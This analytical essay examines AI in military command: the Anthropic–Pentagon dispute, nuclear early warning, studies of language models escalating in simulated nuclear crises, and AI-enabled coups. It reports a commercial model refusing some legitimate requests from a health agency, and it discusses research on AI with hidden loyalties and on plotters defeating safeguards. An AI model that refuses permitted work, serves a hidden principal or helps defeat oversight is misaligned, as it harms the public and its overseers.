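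On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

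### Did Anthropic try to join the chain of command?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits.

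Suppose hundreds of drones are approaching an American base and an officer wants Claude to direct the defence without waiting for human approval. The officer phones Anthropic for permission, and an executive refuses. That executive would have helped decide a particular use of force despite holding no command, and nobody could court-martial them for a bad decision. The Pentagon was right to reject this arrangement.

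Officers know about a fixed prohibition when they buy the software and can plan around it, as they plan around the range of a missile. Anthropic presumably meant its offer of exceptions as a concession, but it would have drawn the company further into operations than a flat refusal would have. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Amodei had also written that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

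The Pentagon's argument about dependence is stronger. Its lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, likewise stresses the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A military that has built one company's model into many of its systems cannot replace it quickly, and the company could use that dependence to press for new terms, leaving commanders to plan around limits that might change.

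Elected leaders also answer for war in ways that companies do not. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei. This is a good reason for officials to decide how the armed forces fight, although the Pentagon weakened it by not publishing its report on the school in Minab. It supports switching to another supplier, but not banning contractors from unrelated business with the company. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to switch, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

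### Is the technology reliable enough?

Anthropic's main objection to autonomous warfare was practical. Amodei wrote that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Language models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

A supplier's warning of this kind deserves attention because the people who trained a model may know of failures its users have not seen. Before White's death in 2003, officers had depended on Raytheon to explain Patriot's false missile tracks. However, the directive already requires named officials to judge reliability, and they must see test results before troops receive an autonomous weapon. Anthropic could have given these officials its evidence and let them decide, but under its contract the company would have decided when its model was reliable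 enough.

Anthropic might reply that those officials can waive the review and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. This reply is serious because a contract for "all lawful uses" adds no limit beyond the law, and the law of armed conflict does not require two under secretaries and a vice chairman to sign off. Only the Pentagon's own policy requires that, and the President ordered a revision of the policy a few months after the dispute began.

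The objection to surveillance depends less on reliability. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" could cover things Congress never considered. Congress should settle the question, but a company can reasonably decline to take part in the meantime.

### Training as a form of control

Katsas pointed out that, under any contract, Anthropic would still shape Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon must therefore keep accepting new versions, and with them Anthropic's choices about what the model will refuse or favour.

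He is right about the influence. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Nobody had intended this, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a solution. A military planner could run into the same problem during an operation, even if the contract allowed the request.

But the argument applies to every AI company. If training counts as manipulation, replacing Anthropic would only make the Pentagon depend on another supplier's training. An "all lawful uses" clause does not solve this either, because a company can sign it and still deliver a model that handles some lawful requests badly.

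Testing is a more direct remedy. Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before approving it for use. These tests let people inside the chain of command decide whether to accept the supplier's work, but they could miss a rare or hidden behaviour, so they do not completely answer Katsas.

### What other companies accepted

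Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January strategy requires "any lawful use" in every AI contract, so companies that have signed since then have presumably accepted that term. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the government was breaking with Anthropic. The deal allegedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. As the head of a rival company, he was not a neutral judge of the contract. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities to support Anthropic.

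If OpenAI's layer can block requests, it could affect an operation more than Anthropic's contract terms did, because an officer who breaks a contract term still gets an answer from the model. The effect would depend largely on whether the Pentagon or OpenAI controls the layer.

### What remains of supplier limits

A supplier can still refuse to sell, but refusing is now riskier. Henderson warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated too. The effects also reach companies that have no dispute with the Pentagon. MeriTalk reported that, in April, contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

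The government has been less strict with itself. By April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited. A supplier evidently keeps some bargaining power even after a designation if officials badly want its model.

Neither Anthropic's limits nor the directive's senior review would have done much to protect the school in Minab. Anthropic prohibited autonomous warfare, but people approved the targets in Iran. The directive covers only weapons, so it probably does not apply to planning software like Maven, and it does not require senior review for a Tomahawk fired at a target an officer selected. While the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over weapons that choose their own targets, officers were already using Claude to help choose targets for ordinary missiles.

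## Decisions on war and nuclear weapons at the top of the chain

A head of state has no superior who can overrule a decision, unlike an officer who picks a target with Maven. In the United States, the President alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and in the worst case has only a few minutes to decide. Governments have shown little interest in handing that decision to a machine, but software could shape almost everything the leader is told before making it.

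### From a satellite to a launch crew

If American satellites detect the heat of rocket engines over Russia, ground radars can confirm the missiles only some minutes later, once they rise above the horizon. Officers at a warning centre in Colorado compare the data and report how confident they are that the attack is real. Commanders then phone the President and go through a set of prepared options. The President picks one and proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. The Pentagon's command centre sends a short coded order to the launch crews, who check it against codes locked in a safe. For land-based missiles, two officers in an underground control centre must turn their keys together.

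A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. As an illustration, if the warning officers needed five of those minutes, the phone call and briefing seven, and the order and launch eight, the President would have ten left to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might land in 12 minutes, which is less time than those steps alone would take. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

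The pressure on a president to decide quickly is partly a policy choice. Submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so a president could wait for proof of an attack and retaliate later. The hurry comes mainly from wanting to fire the land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them in their silos. A government that gave up that option would probably give its leader more time to decide than any software could.

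AI could enter at every stage before the President's choice. A program could distinguish a rocket from a forest fire, merge satellite and radar data into one estimate, guess the enemy's intentions, or rank the options for the briefing. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat whose remarks appear in Inter Press Service's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), accepts that such tools might identify threats more accurately but warns that their speed could leave less time for deliberation. Each side may feel that it has to act sooner because the other's analysis is also faster, which could use up the extra minutes that faster analysis ought to give the President.

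AI outside the chain of command could also make leaders hurry. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) point out that better surveillance could expose mobile missile launchers and submarines. A leader who feared losing them might want to fire early.

### Orders that outlast the leaders

Planners have long worried about an attack that kills leaders or cuts their communications before they can give an order. One remedy is to delegate authority in advance. In 1957, according to declassified records, President Eisenhower approved letting certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and nobody could reach him in time. This kept the chain of command working through people who would be accountable for their actions, but it also meant that a commander who had lost contact and received a mistaken report of an attack might start a nuclear war.

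Each British prime minister writes a letter for every missile submarine, which the captain opens only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. In it, the prime minister may order the captain to retaliate or to hold fire, or may leave the choice to the captain. Like the lieutenant holding a bridge through a night of jamming, the captain acts alone but on instructions written for that situation.

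The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear command with Perimeter, a system often called Dead Hand in the West, which entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later described it to Western researchers.

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave permission in advance.
2. Sensors looked for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
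3. If they detected explosions, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers could fire special rockets that would cross the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

In Perimeter, therefore, the leaders delegated the authority to launch to the duty officers and assigned a machine the task of establishing that nobody above those officers was left. The machine could have got this wrong, because a nuclear accident that also cut the communications cables might have looked much like a successful American attack. The officers, deep underground, would have had little means of checking. They could have refused to launch, but everything they knew would have indicated that their country had been destroyed.

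Yarynich nevertheless thought that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. This is a serious argument, because assured retaliation removes the main reason to launch early. But the leader had to trust the system, and it did nothing to deter the Americans because the Soviet government had kept it secret from them. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

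### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow displayed a warning that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been about 50 percent sure at the time. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

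Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to report, and Russia's mission to the UN insisted in 2006 that no decision to launch could have rested on a single source of data. That may be true, but it is hard to know what the leadership would have done in a year as tense as 1983 with a confirmed warning and a few minutes to decide. Either way, Petrov considered that the label on his screen might be wrong, which the Patriot crews of 2003 did not do.

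Arithmetic was on his side. Suppose that even in a tense period the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and that the satellites would detect 99 per cent of real attacks but raise a false alarm on one night in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is

0.00001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 9 per cent.

If a radar that has the same error rates as the satellite but fails for unrelated reasons also gives the alarm, the probability rises to about 99.9 per cent. This gain depends on the two sources failing independently, and AI could remove that independence. If one program merges the satellite and radar data and shows the officer a single score, an error in the program affects both sources at once.

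Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles would not have helped in every case. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Officers checked the raw reports from satellites and radars and found nothing. They needed access to the data underneath the display, and so would an officer working with AI. (The developers of such an AI would also have to train it on simulated attacks, since nobody has ever recorded a real one.)

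### What governments have promised

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes two of the main pledges and adds its own demands. The pledges differ in how much of the chain of command they cover.

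| Commitment | What people must keep | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | How much a person must do when AI writes the assessment |
| US defence act for 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decision | Warning and advice before the decision |
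| Biden and Xi, 16 November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Everything that leads up to the decision |
| UN resolution, 1 December 2025 | "Human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems | What counts as oversight |

Suppose a warning program estimates a 97 per cent chance of an attack, a tired officer passes the figure on without examining it, and the President orders a launch. This would not breach the understanding between Biden and Xi, because a human made the decision. It would also comply with the defence act if people sent the order and turned the keys. Only the three-power statement and the UN resolution might cover the officer's failure. But the three governments could reply that the officer was "involved", and the UN text does not specify how closely a person must look. American nuclear planning guidance from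 2024, quoted by Erskine and Miller, requires a human "in the loop" for the same actions, those that inform and execute a decision, and raises the same difficulty.

A ban on AI in early warning would close this gap, but it might also rule out software that catches false alarms. A government could instead promise that nobody will recommend a launch until a named officer has examined the raw data from two independent kinds of sensor. This promise would be harder to meet with just a signature, though other countries could not easily verify it.

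The UN resolution also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It uses the word "demands", but Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The nuclear powers all opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia had already voted against it in committee. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes it as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

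A nuclear power might accept that humans should control missile launches but vote against the resolution because it does not want other countries supervising its command system. Still, governments that had themselves promised human control declined to endorse a text asking for it.

On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons named early-warning systems in a call for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

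### Advice on whether to go to war

Leaders usually have days or weeks to decide on a conventional war, so lack of time is a smaller problem. Erskine and Miller argue that AI can still displace a leader's judgement, even when the leader formally makes the decision.

In a hypothetical crisis, a president's neighbour is massing troops on the border. An intelligence agency's software estimates an 80 per cent chance of invasion within three days and recommends a pre-emptive strike. Neither the president nor anyone else in the room can follow how it reached that figure. Because the advice is written in fluent prose, it is easy to mistake for a considered judgement, which strengthens automation bias. Advisers who have relied on the software for years may also have lost the habit of forming their own view of the neighbour. The president still signs the order, but nobody present can argue for a different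 interpretation of the troop build-up.

The neighbour may also misjudge the situation. Deterrence rests partly on each side expecting the other to feel fear, hesitate and recognise signals, and a leader who follows a machine's recommendation may do none of these. If the war turns out to be unjust, the government may be unable to explain why it began. Inquiries normally depend on minutes and memos, and some of the reasoning would not appear in any of them.

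Leaders have always relied on advice they could not check. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, human analysts misled the American and British governments by wrongly concluding that the country had weapons of mass destruction. But the British inquiry could question the officials who had prepared and used the intelligence. An investigator can also question an AI model, but the model cannot be held responsible for its advice, and its explanation of why it gave that advice may be unreliable.

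Erskine and Miller also insist that language models only imitate reasoning. Many AI researchers would dispute this, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If a model reasoned better than the cabinet, ministers would have more reason to defer to it and would probably stop debating sooner.

They also worry that the 18 US intelligence organisations may each build their own AI systems and send the president conflicting advice. This seems less troubling than they suggest. Conflicting advice would be confusing in a crisis, but it would at least give somebody a reason to look at the evidence. Unanimous advice could be more dangerous if all 18 organisations had bought the same model.

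No one knows how far leaders would defer to AI. In one large experiment, Israeli soldiers trusted software less than they trusted human analysts, and Erskine and Miller acknowledge that their own forecast is speculative. They also introduce research by Vold, who thinks AI advice could improve strategic reasoning, for example by making up for fatigue and emotion. A tired president might get a better analysis from AI and also be less inclined to question it.

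### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two studies from 2026 tested how language models behave in such crises. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one and told only the model whose choice had been replaced.

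In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing.

Deadlines seemed to strongly affect the decision to use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. If the effect is real, a model that seemed cautious in testing could become aggressive under the time pressure that a missile warning creates.

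Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for advice on scenarios written by experts. Of the 151 scenarios, 76 were about escalation. The researchers created versions with real countries as the decision-maker, and each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

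Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, 8 to 22 per cent of the time. They chose one of the two nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, since countries differ in how early they threaten nuclear use.

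The two studies' results differ partly because they count different things. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices, and a single nuclear strike was enough for a game to count as nuclear. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time and each choice were independent, 47 per cent of such games would include it. At a rate of about 9 per cent, 95 per cent of games would. Repetition therefore explains a good part of the gap, and the design of the game probably explains much of the rest. Payne gave the models rivals to defeat and, in some scenarios, told them that an opportunity might not come again.

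Neither result is good evidence of what would happen if a real president consulted a model. Payne's models played leaders rather than advising them, in scenarios he calls deliberately artificial, and no human could reject their choices. Models trained on many war games and the writings of Cold War strategists may simply have been playing the part well. Jensen and colleagues offered a fixed list of answers, which left out private messages, consulting allies and asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. They also had no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether a cabinet would have threatened nuclear war more or less often. Both studies used general models, whereas a government might give its own system different instructions and secret documents.

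The inconsistency of the models' answers is harder to set aside. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness. A government could reduce that randomness, but this would make the answers more consistent without making them better founded, and the president might not see how close the model had been to recommending something else.

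Jensen and colleagues want researchers to collect experts' answers to the same scenarios and to study people and models working together. A more direct test would be to give two groups of experienced officials the same crisis, let only one group consult a model, and compare their decisions. Researchers could also count how many officials asked the model the same question twice.

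## Soldiers who can refuse: party control in China and the risk of coups

A head of state's order has no effect until other people carry it out. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead troops into Beijing, and in 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after soldiers refused to storm a parliament building. With machines that always obeyed, leaders would no longer depend on soldiers who can refuse. That would make it easier for a ruler to turn an army on the public, or for a small group to seize a government.

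Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but the law makes refusing risky. According to Lawfare, American military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at their own risk. The presumption doesn't cover a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. If the case goes to a court martial, a judge decides whether the order was lawful, so the soldier has to guess correctly beforehand. The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders* argues that the main safeguard is officers, who swear an oath to the Constitution and should stop an unlawful order before it reaches the ranks.

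Even stating the rule can cause a political fight. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress told American troops in a video, "You can refuse illegal orders". ABC News (2025) reported that President Trump and his administration condemned the message and argued that it encouraged troops to break their oath.

### Beijing in 1989 and Moscow in 1991

On 18 May 1989, with protesters filling Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian came from hospital to a meeting at the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region. His superiors told him to bring 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles of his 38th Group Army into the capital by 20 May. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a translated record of his court martial, includes his account of the meeting.

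Xu asked what "other weapons" his troops should carry, and was told heavy machine guns. He then objected that this was a mass political movement, which the leaders should deal with mainly by political means. If they had to use force, the police should be enough, and if they insisted on the army, they could keep it in the suburbs as a deterrent. He wanted the Party's Politburo, the cabinet and the military leadership to discuss the matter properly. In combat the lines are clear, he said, but here soldiers would be mixed with ordinary people, and whoever carried out the order might become "a sinner of history".

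The prosecution claimed Xu had also said that the state, not the Party, should issue such an order, but Xu denied it. The alleged remark was presumably sensitive because China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and it would have challenged the Party's right to command them.

Xu passed the order on. He phoned his army's political commissar, Wang Fuyi, and by Wang's account said that he could not command the operation and that others should decide who would. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order but that he was unwilling to take part. He was sentenced to five years in prison, which *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* calls relatively lenient. The 38th Group Army entered Beijing without him. On 3 and 4 June soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the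 General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*.

In August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, announced that he was ill, and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, denounced the emergency as unlawful. Thousands of people gathered at the republic's parliament building to protect him, and some tank crews joined them. The plotters planned to assault the building on the night of 20 August, but officers of Alpha Group, a KGB special forces unit, expected a massacre and refused to take part. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day. Participants later disagreed about who had refused first.

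Xu refused alone, and his superiors bypassed him. The Moscow plotters depended on units they could not easily replace, and Yeltsin offered soldiers another leader to obey. The contrast between the two cases fits the political scientist Naunihal Singh's research on coups, which *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies to AI. Singh sees coups largely as a coordination problem, in which each unit's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. A refusal therefore restrains a leader mainly when other soldiers hear of it and expect more refusals. China's leaders never made Xu's case public, but a video of the trial leaked 36 years later.

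### How the Party controls the army

The Communist Party controls the People's Liberation Army (PLA) through a second line of authority alongside the military one. Party committees at each level make the important decisions collectively. A political commissar, responsible for loyalty and personnel, shares the leadership of a unit with its commander. In 1989 a commissar told Xu why the Party wanted the troops. Xu refused to carry out the order, and another commissar took it instead. As the Party intended, the commander's refusal did not stop the unit.

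The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, is at the top of the chain of command. Operational authority runs through Xi under what the Party calls the Chairman Responsibility System. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the commission's vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and its chief of joint staff, Liu Zhenli. The official explanations included corruption, undermining the Chairman Responsibility System and endangering the Party's absolute control of the army, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026). The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reports that the Party expelled both men from its ranks and the armed forces in September.

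China's Central Military Commission was designed for seven members but now has two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, pointed out in August that Xi could fill the vacancies at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee. The committee met in October, and the commission still had two members afterwards, according to *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026). That supports Lim's view that Xi accepts the vacancies, either for the sake of loyalty or because he sees the commission as increasingly ceremonial.

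### What Chinese military writers say about machines

Lim searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper. The newspaper has consistently held that AI may sort data and draft options, but a human commander makes the final decision. A 2025 article gives much the same reason as the French ethics committee, that only a human can bear responsibility.

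Between 2018 and 2025, the number of articles that explicitly reserve the final decision for a commander rose from 45 to 153. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share containing this reassurance grew only from about 5 to 6 per cent. Lim counted keywords rather than interpreting each article, and the newspaper prints only what the leadership authorises, so the figures do not show what officers think.

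The newspaper's writers also warn that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets, and that one trained on a narrow set of examples can score well on tests yet have little real ability. Its mentions of data fabrication rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. Yet Lim found no article that linked the purges to false reports and those reports to bad military AI.

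Suppose a brigade commander who has watched two superiors disappear reports that 90 of his 100 vehicles work, when only 60 do. A program that plans an operation from such reports will assign the brigade tasks it cannot perform, and the plan will still look precise. The Party evidently knows that officers file false reports, since rules it issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". Lim notes that false reports are much less of a problem for systems that work mainly from sensors, such as those that track submarines.

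### A threat to the Party or a tool for its leader

AI could weaken the Party's control because nobody can fully see why a model produces a given answer. A commissar can interview an officer, read his file and ask his colleagues about him, but has no comparable way to judge a model's reliability. The Party would also depend on the engineers who train the model. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues more generally that AI gives rulers more capacity but also makes them dependent on the systems and their suppliers.

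The *PLA Daily* seldom defends human command as a way of protecting the Party, which suggests that this worry may not dominate Chinese military thinking. Articles that defend human command in operational terms outnumber those that invoke party control by more than 20 to one. Lim rightly warns against making too much of this ratio, because in China an argument about battlefield command can also serve a political purpose.

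The other reading is that AI attracts leaders who distrust their officers. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for AI in every domain, including decision-support software. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, whose work Lim discusses, conclude that China's leaders may want such software to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps and a chain of command they do not fully trust.

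This reading fits the purchases better, but most of the evidence is about incompetence rather than disobedience. Decision-support software can replace some of a general's judgement, but a leader who used it would still need thousands of soldiers to obey an order to send armoured vehicles into a square. To avoid another refusal like Xu's, Xi would have to automate the units themselves.

A machine might also be easier to vet than a general, even if its workings are opaque. Xu had served for nearly four decades before anyone learned how he would respond to a martial-law order. Engineers could give a model ten thousand simulated orders like that and count the refusals. The tests would be imperfect, because a model may behave differently in a real crisis, but the Party cannot test its generals this way. Opacity may therefore worry commissars, who would lose part of their job, more than it worries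 the Party's leader.

### Seizing power without soldiers' consent

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this kind of obedience endangers democracies as well as dictatorships. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, resign or warn the public. A person would no longer need their consent if AI could do all of their jobs and engineers trained it to follow that person alone.

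They are writing about AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, which outperforms top human experts and can control robots able to replace soldiers. They expect armies to be cautious with such machines, but also to fear falling behind a rival. In one of their scenarios, a government facing a growing foreign threat rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, including ones that make a coup possible.

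A coup would not require the whole army to consist of machines. Davidson and colleagues cite past coups in which 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana. Such small groups succeeded only where the rest of the army stood aside, which makes these examples less alarming. In a half-automated army, the human half could still intervene, but its members would have to be willing to fight machines that lacked Alpha Group's reluctance to kill fellow citizens.

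The paper describes two further dangers. An AI system might have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army while serving somebody outside the chain of command. A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover or break into military networks. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties and armies to buy from several suppliers, so that one compromised product could not control most of the force.

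Human refusals are also hard to predict, which deters plotters. A general planning a coup has to sound out colleagues, any of whom may report the conversation, and after winning over one colonel he still knows little about the next. Someone with private access to a military model could test its response without alerting anyone, and the result would hold for every unit if they all ran the same model.

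A reader of an online version of the paper *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it to hand the power over, and would have few people left to control it. This might deter a careful plotter, but it should not reassure the public much, because a reckless one could carry out a successful coup and then lose control of the machines.

The same technology might more often strengthen existing rulers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government normally can't do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, and that automation would weaken this restraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who suppresses uprisings with drones and robots that follow every order. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* also describes consolidation as probably more plausible than a coup. In China,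 consolidation is the more immediate danger, because the Party already commands the army and would only need to stop depending on people like Xu.

### Testing three safeguards on 1989 and 1991

Davidson and colleagues propose several rules for military AI. We can apply three of them to the crises in Beijing and Moscow by supposing that the troops had been machines.

| Rule | Beijing, 1989 | Moscow, 1991 |
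|---|---|---|
| Obey the law before the commander | Might prevent the shooting, but probably not the deployment | Depends on whom the software recognises as president |
| Require several senior officials to approve | Little effect, since the leadership had decided | Little effect, since the senior security officials were plotters |
| Never use autonomous weapons against citizens | Blocks the shooting if the leaders cannot remove the rule | Blocks the assault on the same condition |

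*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the first rule. It argues that AI agents in government should serve their superiors only within the law, and not be "AI henchmen" that break the law whenever this would help their superiors and carry little risk of trouble for those superiors. Because the threat of prison cannot restrain software, the paper proposes designing AI agents to follow the law, and barring them from certain government jobs unless tests show that they do so rigorously. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that these tests should include instructions to break the law.

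Such a system would catch crude abuses, such as an order to arrest a legislature, but it would not settle whether to obey a lawful order that is unwise or unethical. China's constitution let the cabinet impose martial law in part of a city, and the cabinet did so in Beijing on 20 May. Law-following machines would probably have entered the city that day, though they might have refused to fire on unarmed people. Xu's main objection was that the order was unwise and would end in bloodshed. Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, argues that the professional code of American officers makes conflicting demands in such cases, because it requires them to obey lawful orders and disobey unethical ones.

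In Moscow, the plotters claimed that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president had lawfully taken over, but soldiers could listen to Yeltsin, talk to the crowd and doubt the story. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI will usually have less information about its surroundings than people do and be easier to fool. They add that a leader could search for a legal loophole that AI might accept but human officers would not take seriously.

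They offer two ways to share control. An army could keep its ordinary hierarchy and put each small group of machines under a different officer, so that a general who wanted to use many machines would have to persuade many officers. Or it could let machines operate in large groups but require several officials to approve their orders, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. The first seems better because it keeps more people in a position to refuse. The second would have failed in Moscow if the approvers had been the ministers for defence and the interior and the head of the KGB. At least one approver must come from outside the executive, and the leader must not be able to dismiss that person quickly, because, as Xi's purges show, a committee does little to restrain a chairman who can remove its members.

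*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* suggests testing any such arrangement by asking whether one coalition could disable every means of recovery. Suppose a country relies on a court veto, an emergency off-switch and a second supplier's machines. If the defence minister controls the switch and both suppliers' machines, and can ignore the court, one person can defeat all three safeguards. The switch also needs protection, since a plotter could use it to shut down the machines that might resist.

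The third rule, which Davidson and colleagues call more speculative, would let autonomous weapons fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could deal with an uprising by citizens. This rule is the simplest of the three and the easiest to test, since the software would not have to decide who was right in a constitutional crisis. The software would still have to tell citizens from invaders, and a ruler might describe protesters as foreign fighters. Unarmed robots could also block streets and follow people without breaking the rule. The rule protects the public only if the army keeps enough human soldiers that leaders cannot do without them.

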